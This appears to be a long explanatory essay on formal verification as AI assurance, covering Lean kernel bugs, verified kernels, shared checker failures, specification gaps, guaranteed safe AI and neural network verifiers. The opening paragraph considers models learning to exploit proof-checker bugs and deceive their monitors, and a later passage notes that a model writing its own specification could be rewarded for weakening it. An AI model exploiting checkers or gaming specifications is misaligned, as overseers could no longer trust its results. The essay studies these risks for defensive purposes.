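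*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, argues that models will learn to exploit a checker without being asked to if they have to get past it during training. A model trained to defeat both a proof checker and the systems that monitor it might also be good at deceiving people. In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Breitner (2026) regards the worry as theoretical so far, having seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. The bugs show that models can find such exploits, but they are little evidence of whether a model would choose to.

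### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers fixed the bugs and added further checks to the official kernel, but testing could not show that they had found every bug. In October, de Moura (2026) announced a more thorough response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A new command, `lake check`, compiles a project, exports it and rechecks it with the official kernel, all inside a sandbox. A stricter setting also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a checker, had 36 checkers by December.

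Using more kernels makes it more likely that one of them will catch a false proof, but ruling out programming mistakes altogether requires proving that a kernel never accepts a false proof. Breitner first tried something more modest. On 30 July he started a program that was meant to use a simpler system, based on set theory, to justify each step it took. This would have shown that a particular accepted proof was sound, much as a certifying compiler proves something about each program it compiles, but it wouldn't have shown anything general about the checker. The program could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up.

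Con-leche works more like CompCert, the compiler with a proof that covers every translation. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set, and each object of the type to a member of that set. Statements are types, so a statement with a proof corresponds to a set that has a member. False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, because the empty set would then have a member.

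Even with the guarantee, the con-leche kernel executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib. The check takes about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the program that runs is produced by Lean's compiler and relies on Lean's runtime. A fault in either could still let a false proof through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler fault would have to affect both versions in the same way to get a false proof past them, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers share such a fault.

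### What the verified kernels rest on

Con-leche's proof is written in Lean, and Lean's official kernel checked it. This looks circular, because doubts about that kernel motivated con-leche.

Relying on the official kernel for con-leche's guarantee is only partly circular. The kernel had to be right about just one proof, whereas checking proofs from strangers requires it to have no fault that any of them could find and exploit. A hidden fault in the kernel undermines the guarantee only if that one proof depends on it, and other kernels can check the same proof too. The proof could still depend on a fault without anyone noticing, particularly since an AI model wrote it, but people are trusting much less than before. Someone also has to read the theorem to make sure that it rules out false proofs.

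The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Engineering cannot remove this kind of assumption, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that one system is sound therefore always depends on another system. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner as reassurance. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century, and an inconsistency in it would undermine much more than Lean.

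More ordinary faults are a greater concern for someone relying on a proof about software or a neural network. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could in rare cases cause Lean to produce unsound results.

### Is a second checker worth having?

In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) still presented independent kernels as a major strength, on the grounds that disagreements between them expose bugs "that neither would catch alone". The Collatz proof appeared the next month, and both kernels accepted it.

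In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as support for an old complaint that systems like Lean gain little from storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

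Paulson prefers a design from the 1970s, which Isabelle uses. The programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so the system can discard each proof step after carrying it out. He also prefers a kernel that assumes very little. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining complicated kinds of data, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle constructs such data from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the still simpler HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

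His claim about independent checkers went out of date within two days. On 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other mistakes that Selsam had found in the kernel. The later bugs produced a more mixed record:

| Fault in Lean's official kernel or runtime | How nanoda fared |
|---|---|
| Missing check on nested data types (the Collatz proof) | An old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug |
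| Further mistakes found with OpenAI's help, six fixes in all | Caught all of them |
| Saved answers that depended on the order of questions | Caught both known exploits |
| A test that answered "no" instead of rejecting the input | Accepted the false proof as well |
| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | Unaffected, as it does not use that runtime |

People found these bugs by looking for them, so Paulson could still say that a second checker had not saved anyone from an error in real mathematical work. But AI assurance has to plan for this kind of deliberate search.

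De Moura also argues that stored proofs isolate the kernel, which can check a finished proof in its own process without running any of the code that produced it. In the kind of system Paulson prefers, checking a library normally means running its source, so the user has to trust the programming language to keep hostile code away from the kernel. For 17 million lines of AI-written source, this isolation probably justifies the 61.6-gigabyte export.

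The two sides agree on more than Paulson's car analogy suggests. Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's rules and working on smaller kernels. While working on his abandoned checker, Breitner wrote a tool that constructs Lean's complicated data types from a few basic ones, much as Paulson recommends. The tool caught both exploits of the saved-answers bug. Paulson describes Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice for soundness, and Breitner calls verified checkers "the real fix".

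### When checkers fail together

A second checker is less useful if it tends to fail on the same proofs as the first. If two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a particular kind of fault, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a cause that affects both. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.0001, and each checker fails separately with probability 0.0009. The probability that both miss the fault is about 0.0001 + 0.0009², or roughly one in 10,000. That is still ten times better than one checker alone, but a hundred times worse than if the failures were independent.

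Adding a third checker with the same shared weakness would hardly improve on the one-in-10,000 chance that every checker misses the fault. If all three were fully independent, that chance would fall to one in a billion. Making the two existing checkers less alike would be more useful than adding a third with the same weakness. If only a hundredth of their failures had a shared cause, both would miss the fault about once in 91,000 cases.

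The 0.001 is invented, but a tenth is not an absurd figure for the shared part. One of the ten fixes to the official kernel and runtime in the table was for a fault that also let a false proof past nanoda. The sample is small, and some of the ten faults may never have allowed a false proof.

Lean's checkers share several possible causes of failure. lean4lean used a method for handling new data types copied from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too. Checkers written in Lean share a compiler and a runtime. All of Lean's checkers implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could affect them all. The consistency proof helps guard against such a flaw, but adding another checker would not. And if a theorem is stated incorrectly, all the checkers will still accept a correct proof of it.

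These calculations describe faults that turn up by chance. The Collatz proof passed two checkers by combining two unrelated bugs in one file, not by chance. Even two checkers with entirely separate faults may give little protection against someone who can search for such combinations, because a single proof can exploit both. Making many attempts can have a similar effect. If an AI model submits a million different attempts to prove a false claim, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping through, the checker will accept about 100, all in error. A developer who uses a checker to filter a model's output at this scale needs a much lower failure rate than a mathematician who checks one paper, and has more reason to insist on a verified kernel.

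### Proofs too large to recheck

Independent checking may also become impractical as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current approach to external kernels does not scale to such sizes. If the export grew in proportion to the source, a billion lines would produce a file of about 3.6 terabytes, which few computers outside data centres could hold and check. Independent checking would then again depend on the few organisations that own large enough machines, some of which also write the proofs.

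Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on incremental checking, in which a kernel rechecks only what has changed. Incremental checking should help with a library of mathematics, where new theorems leave most old ones unchanged, but it may help less with neural networks. A proof that mentioned each weight of a large language model only once would have billions of entries, and further training can change nearly all of them.

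## The statement that people still have to read

A proof checker can't test whether the statement it is given matches what somebody intended, because the intention exists only in ordinary prose and in people's heads. People therefore still have to read the statement, and the longer it is, the less reading a machine check saves them. For many of the things people want from AI systems, nobody knows how to write such a statement.

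### Mistakes that a proof exposes and mistakes that it hides

The first of Buzzard's four questions about a Lean proof was whether its formal statement matches the intended theorem. His blog, Xena, illustrates this with an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The incorrect version makes the same claim about Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This claim is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well-formed without being true.

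Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes the claim too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author had excluded zero but accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4. The claim would be true and far easier to prove, since Fermat proved the case n = 4. Every checker would accept the proof, and only someone reading the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

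In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of these, or about one in eight, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formal versions were incomplete. The Lean proofs may all be valid, but the presence of Lean code doesn't mean that a paper's main theorem has a formal proof.

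### Statements too long to read

Reading the statement is a small job if it fits on a page, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. A theorem lists them all, and a formal statement of it has to define each of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups on the list. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the theorem in 2026. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. At a minute a line, reading them would take more than two working weeks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry,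 takes over 10,000 lines of Lean beyond what Mathlib already contains, not counting any proof.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is right. That is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false. If a faulty definition had dropped a real sporadic group from the list, for example, a proof should be impossible. But if the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

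This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because many experts had already read Mathlib's definitions. AI safety has no comparable library of definitions that people have examined and agreed on.

### From the world to the numbers

Some requirements for an AI system are easy to state exactly, but for others, any exact version is a poor substitute. The versions in this table are invented.

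| What people want | A version that a program can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients get similar doses | If two patients differ only in weight, and by at most a kilogram, their doses differ by at most 1 milligram | Whether either dose is right |
| The network reads scans accurately | It agrees with the radiologist on at least 9,900 of these 10,000 scans | All other scans, and the radiologist's mistakes |
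| The chatbot gives no harmful advice | No answer contains a phrase from a fixed list | Harmful advice in other words |

Neural network verifiers typically prove bounds on how much the output can change, and anyone can establish accuracy on a fixed set of scans by running the network on them. Ruling out harm is much harder. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about edge cases of harm, and lying and following instructions raise similar problems.

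A substitute that works in ordinary use may stop working once a system optimises for it. The phrase list might catch most harmful advice today, but a model trained to avoid the phrases could learn to give the same advice without them.

Even a requirement with a plain physical meaning must be translated before a network verifier can use it. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives the example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A neural network reads the car's last two measured positions across the road and adjusts its sideways velocity. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

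With no steering and a steady wind, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last, so its next position, measured from the middle of the road, would be twice its current position minus its previous one. The network's output changes this position. Daggitt and colleagues require that if both sensor readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle, then twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, plus the network's output, lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. Sensor errors can add at most 0.75 metres, because one reading counts twice, and a shift in the wind can add at most 1 metre. The total stays below 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres, which is half the width of the road.

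The network doesn't receive metres, however. The software first rescales positions from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1. With x₀ and x₁ for the rescaled current and previous readings and y for the output, the condition becomes:

If x₀ and x₁ both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.

The verifier tests this version, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it concerns a road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to prove that conditions like this one guarantee what people asked for. Developers often write the requirement three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree. With the tool Vehicle, they write it once, in metres, and a compiler produces the other versions. A road engineer can then read the requirement, but the result depends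 on the compiler translating it correctly.

The car's two inputs have known physical meanings, but a chatbot receives text, and no formula connects a text with what its reader will do next.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach they call guaranteed safe AI, which handles requirements about the world by including a description of the world in the proof. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model. In the car example, the world model covers the road, the wind and the sensor, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

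They first argue that testing is weak. Testers can miss a serious failure that a more skilled attacker might find. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. In other fields, theory has succeeded where trial and error failed. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood bridges better.

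The approach also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. The verifier can check each output instead of the network, acting as a gatekeeper that blocks any action without a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give their highest grade of assurance to proofs short enough for people to read, but add that the next grade down is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. But they want people to be able to understand and audit the world model. People therefore have to read this description of the world instead of the network, and it may or may not be shorter.

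In 2024 the verifier looked like a serious obstacle because formal proofs took experts years of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of that work, and it now has for software. The remaining dispute is mostly about the world model and the specification.

### Can the world model be good enough?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, largely agrees about today's models and gives this as the reason for using gatekeepers.

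In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) uses a Mars landing to show how little of a physical outcome a proof may cover. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that carried the Perseverance rover. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proofs did not address the rest.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 10 or 49, and a proof that holds for every value below 50 holds in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly, by having the model list a range of things people might do and requiring safety under all of them. The range is hard to choose, because if it is too narrow it will leave out what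 somebody actually does, and if it is too wide almost no AI action will meet the requirement.

The model can also include a probability that it is wrong. If that probability is at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, a plan proved safe over 1,000 steps has a probability of at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, of being safe in reality. Over 10,000 steps the guarantee falls to 37 percent. Ammann therefore suggests verifying short stretches, with a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and a cautious backup system that takes over if they diverge. But the 1 in 10,000 has to come from observation or judgement, so the guarantee can be no stronger than the evidence for that number.

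This is even harder if a machine learns the world model from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because an error in what the system observes or remembers can later lead to an unsafe decision. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, and cites earlier work in which the error of learned models could be measured. A verifier could at least include that error in its calculation.

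Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model requires people to write theirs down. This is an advantage over an argument from tests, where the assumption that the future will resemble the tests can go unstated, but the written assumptions can still be false.

### Can anyone specify harm?

DNA synthesis machines, which build genetic material to order, became the main test case in this dispute. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, the best simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life.

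The proposal's defenders answer by changing the statement. Ammann suggests proving only that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, by modelling how each would interact with the proteins on the cell's surface. This rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, goes further, suggesting that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences. The machine's gatekeeper then only has to establish that an order is on the list.

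Both replacements are easier to prove than "this DNA is harmless", but they cover less. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and a rule about how viruses enter cells would not stop that. Omohundro's list works better because the board judges what is harmful, and the formal statement only records its decision. People still have to make that judgement, which is the hard part, and any new sequence has to wait for it.

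Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a statement about positions and speeds. Specifying the whole system works where the harm is a physical event, but it doesn't help with Dickson's example of a chatbot whose answers somebody might use to mislead voters. Even a genuine photograph can mislead if someone presents it out of context, and the developer can't know who will see it.

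The two sides hardly disagree about chatbots. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for them, because language is such an open domain that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". The approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. That excludes the systems most people now mean by AI, at least when those systems talk directly to users.

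### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

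In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the necessary abilities soon. Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann set out a revised plan that moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification, and conceded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications in the physical world and put cybersecurity first.

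Software suits the method better than hospitals or power grids do, because its world model can be little more than a description of a computer. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of threats behind it may omit real attacks. ARIA therefore plans to pay an independent team to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof would suggest that something is missing from the statement or its assumptions. The first projects were due to start in September 2026.

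In the revised plan, Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that humans need to audit these carefully. Part of the programme's money goes to tools to help them do this.

### Ways to test a statement

AI models can help with specifications as well as proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them draft specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ, although they report no trial of this. The last seems the most useful, because people judge a concrete case more reliably than a formula. Suppose one draft for the hospital's device forbids any dose above 50 milligrams, and another forbids more than half a milligram per kilogram. A program could show a pharmacist the case of a 20-kilogram child who gets 45 milligrams, which the first draft allows and the second forbids,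 and the pharmacist would know at once which draft was wrong.

Letting a model draft the specification is riskier, particularly if the same model has to produce the proof. A weaker specification is easier to prove, so training that rewards finished proofs would also reward specifications that leave things out.

Another method is to prove small "sanity theorems" about the statement, whose results people already know. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for the Riemann hypothesis by removing one clause at a time and proving in Lean what changes. Without the clause that excludes negative even numbers, −2 is a counterexample and the formal statement is false, so the clause is necessary. The clause that excludes the number 1 makes no difference, but only by luck. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction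 happens to give about −0.977. If it had given 0, the formal statement would have been false without that clause. The first formal version, by the mathematician David Loeffler, left the clause out, and Buzzard and a colleague, Jordan Ellenberg, spotted the problem.

The same method would reduce how much people have to read for the finite simple groups. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that gives any other number is wrong. A definition that gives 7,920 could still describe a different group, and ruling that out would require more theorems. For an AI system, developers could prove that a specification rules out every accident on record. This would catch a specification too weak to forbid known disasters, but would provide no evidence about kinds of disaster nobody had thought of.

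Finally, two groups could formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If the proof fails, at least one group has probably made a mistake. Matching text is not enough to show that two versions are equivalent. A shorter version of the Riemann proof, released on 25 November, uses the same file of statements as Alpöge's original but a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some underlying definitions differed, and reported that nobody on his side had formally checked that the two were equivalent.

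Two groups that formalise a statement separately can share a misunderstanding, and showing that their versions are equivalent would not reveal it. In mathematics, they are at least trying to formalise the same thing. But two groups formalising "harm" might produce different definitions without either making an error, because they disagree about what should count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to settle such questions, and ARIA's programme includes research on how people with conflicting preferences could decide which risks to accept.

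## Neural network verifiers and automated circuit discovery

A neural network verifier can test conditions like the rescaled one on the car's steering network. It tries either to prove the condition for every input in a region or to find an input that breaks it. Researchers have also begun to use verifiers to test whether a circuit, a small part of a network, gives the same answers as the whole network. Verifiers are the most direct way to prove claims about learned weights, but they work only on fairly small networks and sometimes give wrong answers.

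### Bounding and splitting

The function that many networks use to replace negative numbers with zero is named ReLU (rectified linear unit). Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1. A verifier starts by bounding each unit. Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it treats the units separately, as if both could reach 1 at once, when one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1.

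The verifier can then split the region at zero:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is at most 1.

Every x falls under one of the two cases, so the claim is true. The two cases together form a certificate, because anyone can check them without working out where to split.

Splitting helps because each ReLU is linear within each case, so the verifier only has to solve linear equations and inequalities. But each unit can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision and are a standard test for verifiers, have 300 units each. Verifiers therefore try to split as little as possible and rely on better bounds.

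A sloped line often gives a better bound than a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves 1, which proves the claim without any split. This works because the lines capture how one unit falls as the other rises. In deeper networks the bounds still loosen from layer to layer, so some splitting is still needed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools in the annual competition combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

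### How large a network can be

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a region, a condition and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the condition or finding a valid counterexample. The table gives the best tool's result on four sets of problems. Parameters are the weights and other numbers learned during training.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
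| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (larger image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The organisers included it to push the tools towards larger networks, so its size is weak evidence of what verifiers can routinely prove. The cGAN networks are better evidence. Each one generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance from the picture. The condition to be verified is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance.

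However, parameter counts can be misleading. The cGAN networks are large, but only five inputs vary, each over a small range. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller, but every colour value in an image can change, so the input region has 3,072 dimensions. The team that proposed those problems also removed any that a simple method could already prove, so an 80 percent success rate understates what the tools can do with such networks.

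Verifiers have improved a great deal. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But large language models have at least a hundred times as many parameters as the largest cGAN network. There is also a problem set for vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models, but its designers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters.

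One set of problems does concern language, although the verified networks have only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network classifies the list, deciding, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof would not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it assumes that the language model, which nobody has verified, gives similar lists to sentences with the same meaning.

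### When verifiers are wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs written for speed, and they have bugs. Of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one incorrect answer on the main set of problems, counting missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and nnenum had 58. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. A tool loses 15 times as many points for an incorrect answer as it earns for a correct one.

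The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If the tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof is scored as correct. Even a counterexample can be hard to judge. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples broke the condition on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The number of incorrect answers from one tool, CORA, rose from 2 to 20 when the organisers allowed for tiny discrepancies.

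Two sets of problems test the verifiers themselves. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one by turning logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find.

Trust is a more pressing question for Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, which developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and the organisers did not list it among the tools with incorrect answers. That is a good record, but most of the problems had no known answer, so errors could have gone unnoticed. People could rely on such a tool with more confidence if it supplied proofs, because they could check the proofs without trusting the tool, just as Necula and Lee's consumer could check the proof for a packet filter without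 trusting its producer.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such check when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) therefore changed the verifier Marabou to produce a proof in those cases. They knew of no other neural network verifier that could do this at the time.

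Marabou's proof is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf, where a branch ends, holds a list of numbers. Multiplying each of the network's equations by its number and adding the results produces a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear algebra, guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints cannot all be true.

The network from the start of this section is an example. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), so that y − p − q = 0, and suppose the verifier is searching for an input with y > 1.

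- In the case x ≥ 0, it also knows that p − x = 0 and q = 0. The leaf's list is (1, 1), meaning that the checker should add the first two equations once each. This gives y = x + q. Since x is at most 1 and q is 0, y is at most 1, which contradicts the assumption.
- In the case x ≤ 0, it knows that q + x = 0 and p = 0. The list is again (1, 1), and the sum gives y = p − x. Since −x is at most 1 and p is 0, y is again at most 1.

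The checker adds the equations, compares the results with the bounds and confirms that the two cases cover every x. It doesn't need to search. On the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs added an average of 5.7 percent to Marabou's running time, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the problem.

The difficulty is the size of the proofs. Their size depends heavily on how many splits Marabou makes, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Marabou also derives many intermediate facts, or lemmas, such as that a certain unit can never be positive in a certain case, and stores each with its own proof, whether or not the lemma is useful later.

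*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to discard lemmas. The program starts from the contradiction at each leaf, traces which lemmas it depends on and deletes the others. It then deletes lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. A leaf's sum only has to be below zero, so if it is −2 and one lemma contributes −1, the contradiction still holds without that lemma. The table shows the average effect of the two steps on four sets of problems. Size is the number of lists like (1, 1) in the proof.

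| Problems | Size before | Size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| CORA image classifiers | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 seconds | 266 seconds |

Across six sets of problems, the best version of the method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. For the image classifiers, the cut in checking time determined whether checking a proof was faster than finding it. Before the change, finding a proof took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking it took longer.

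Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more often. Limited to 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. A version that deleted unused lemmas as it worked never ran out of memory and proved 107 claims instead of 82, although 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit.

The networks have 300 units, and even after minimisation the average proof about them contains 52,890 lists of numbers. A person who spent a minute on each list would need about 22 working weeks to read one proof, and would learn hardly anything about how the network avoids collisions.

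The proof checker itself also needs to be verified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou, is written in C++ and calculates with rounded numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, where developers can also prove the checker correct. Lean's developers later chose the same remedy for their kernel. Marabou can also produce proofs for only some of the kinds of network and condition it supports, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

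Verifiers can therefore handle larger networks than those for which they supply proofs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues used every set of competition problems on which the proof-producing Marabou ran reasonably well, and the biggest network among them had seven layers of 250 units. For networks anywhere near the size of the 68-million-parameter ones, people mostly have to trust the verifier's result without a proof. The competition's organisers describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

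### Finding circuits automatically

A verifier's proof covers what a network does, while a circuit is meant to show which parts do it. Researchers found the early circuits largely by hand, patching one attention head after another. Automated circuit discovery hands this work to a program. The method that established the approach is ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. Methods of this kind typically work as follows:

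1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Choose a component, often beginning near the output, and replace its activation (the numbers it passes on) with zero, its average value or the value it takes on a different input.
3. Compare the output with that of the intact network on a set of sample inputs.
4. If the output barely changes, leave the component out for good. Otherwise put it back.
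5. Repeat until every component has had its turn.

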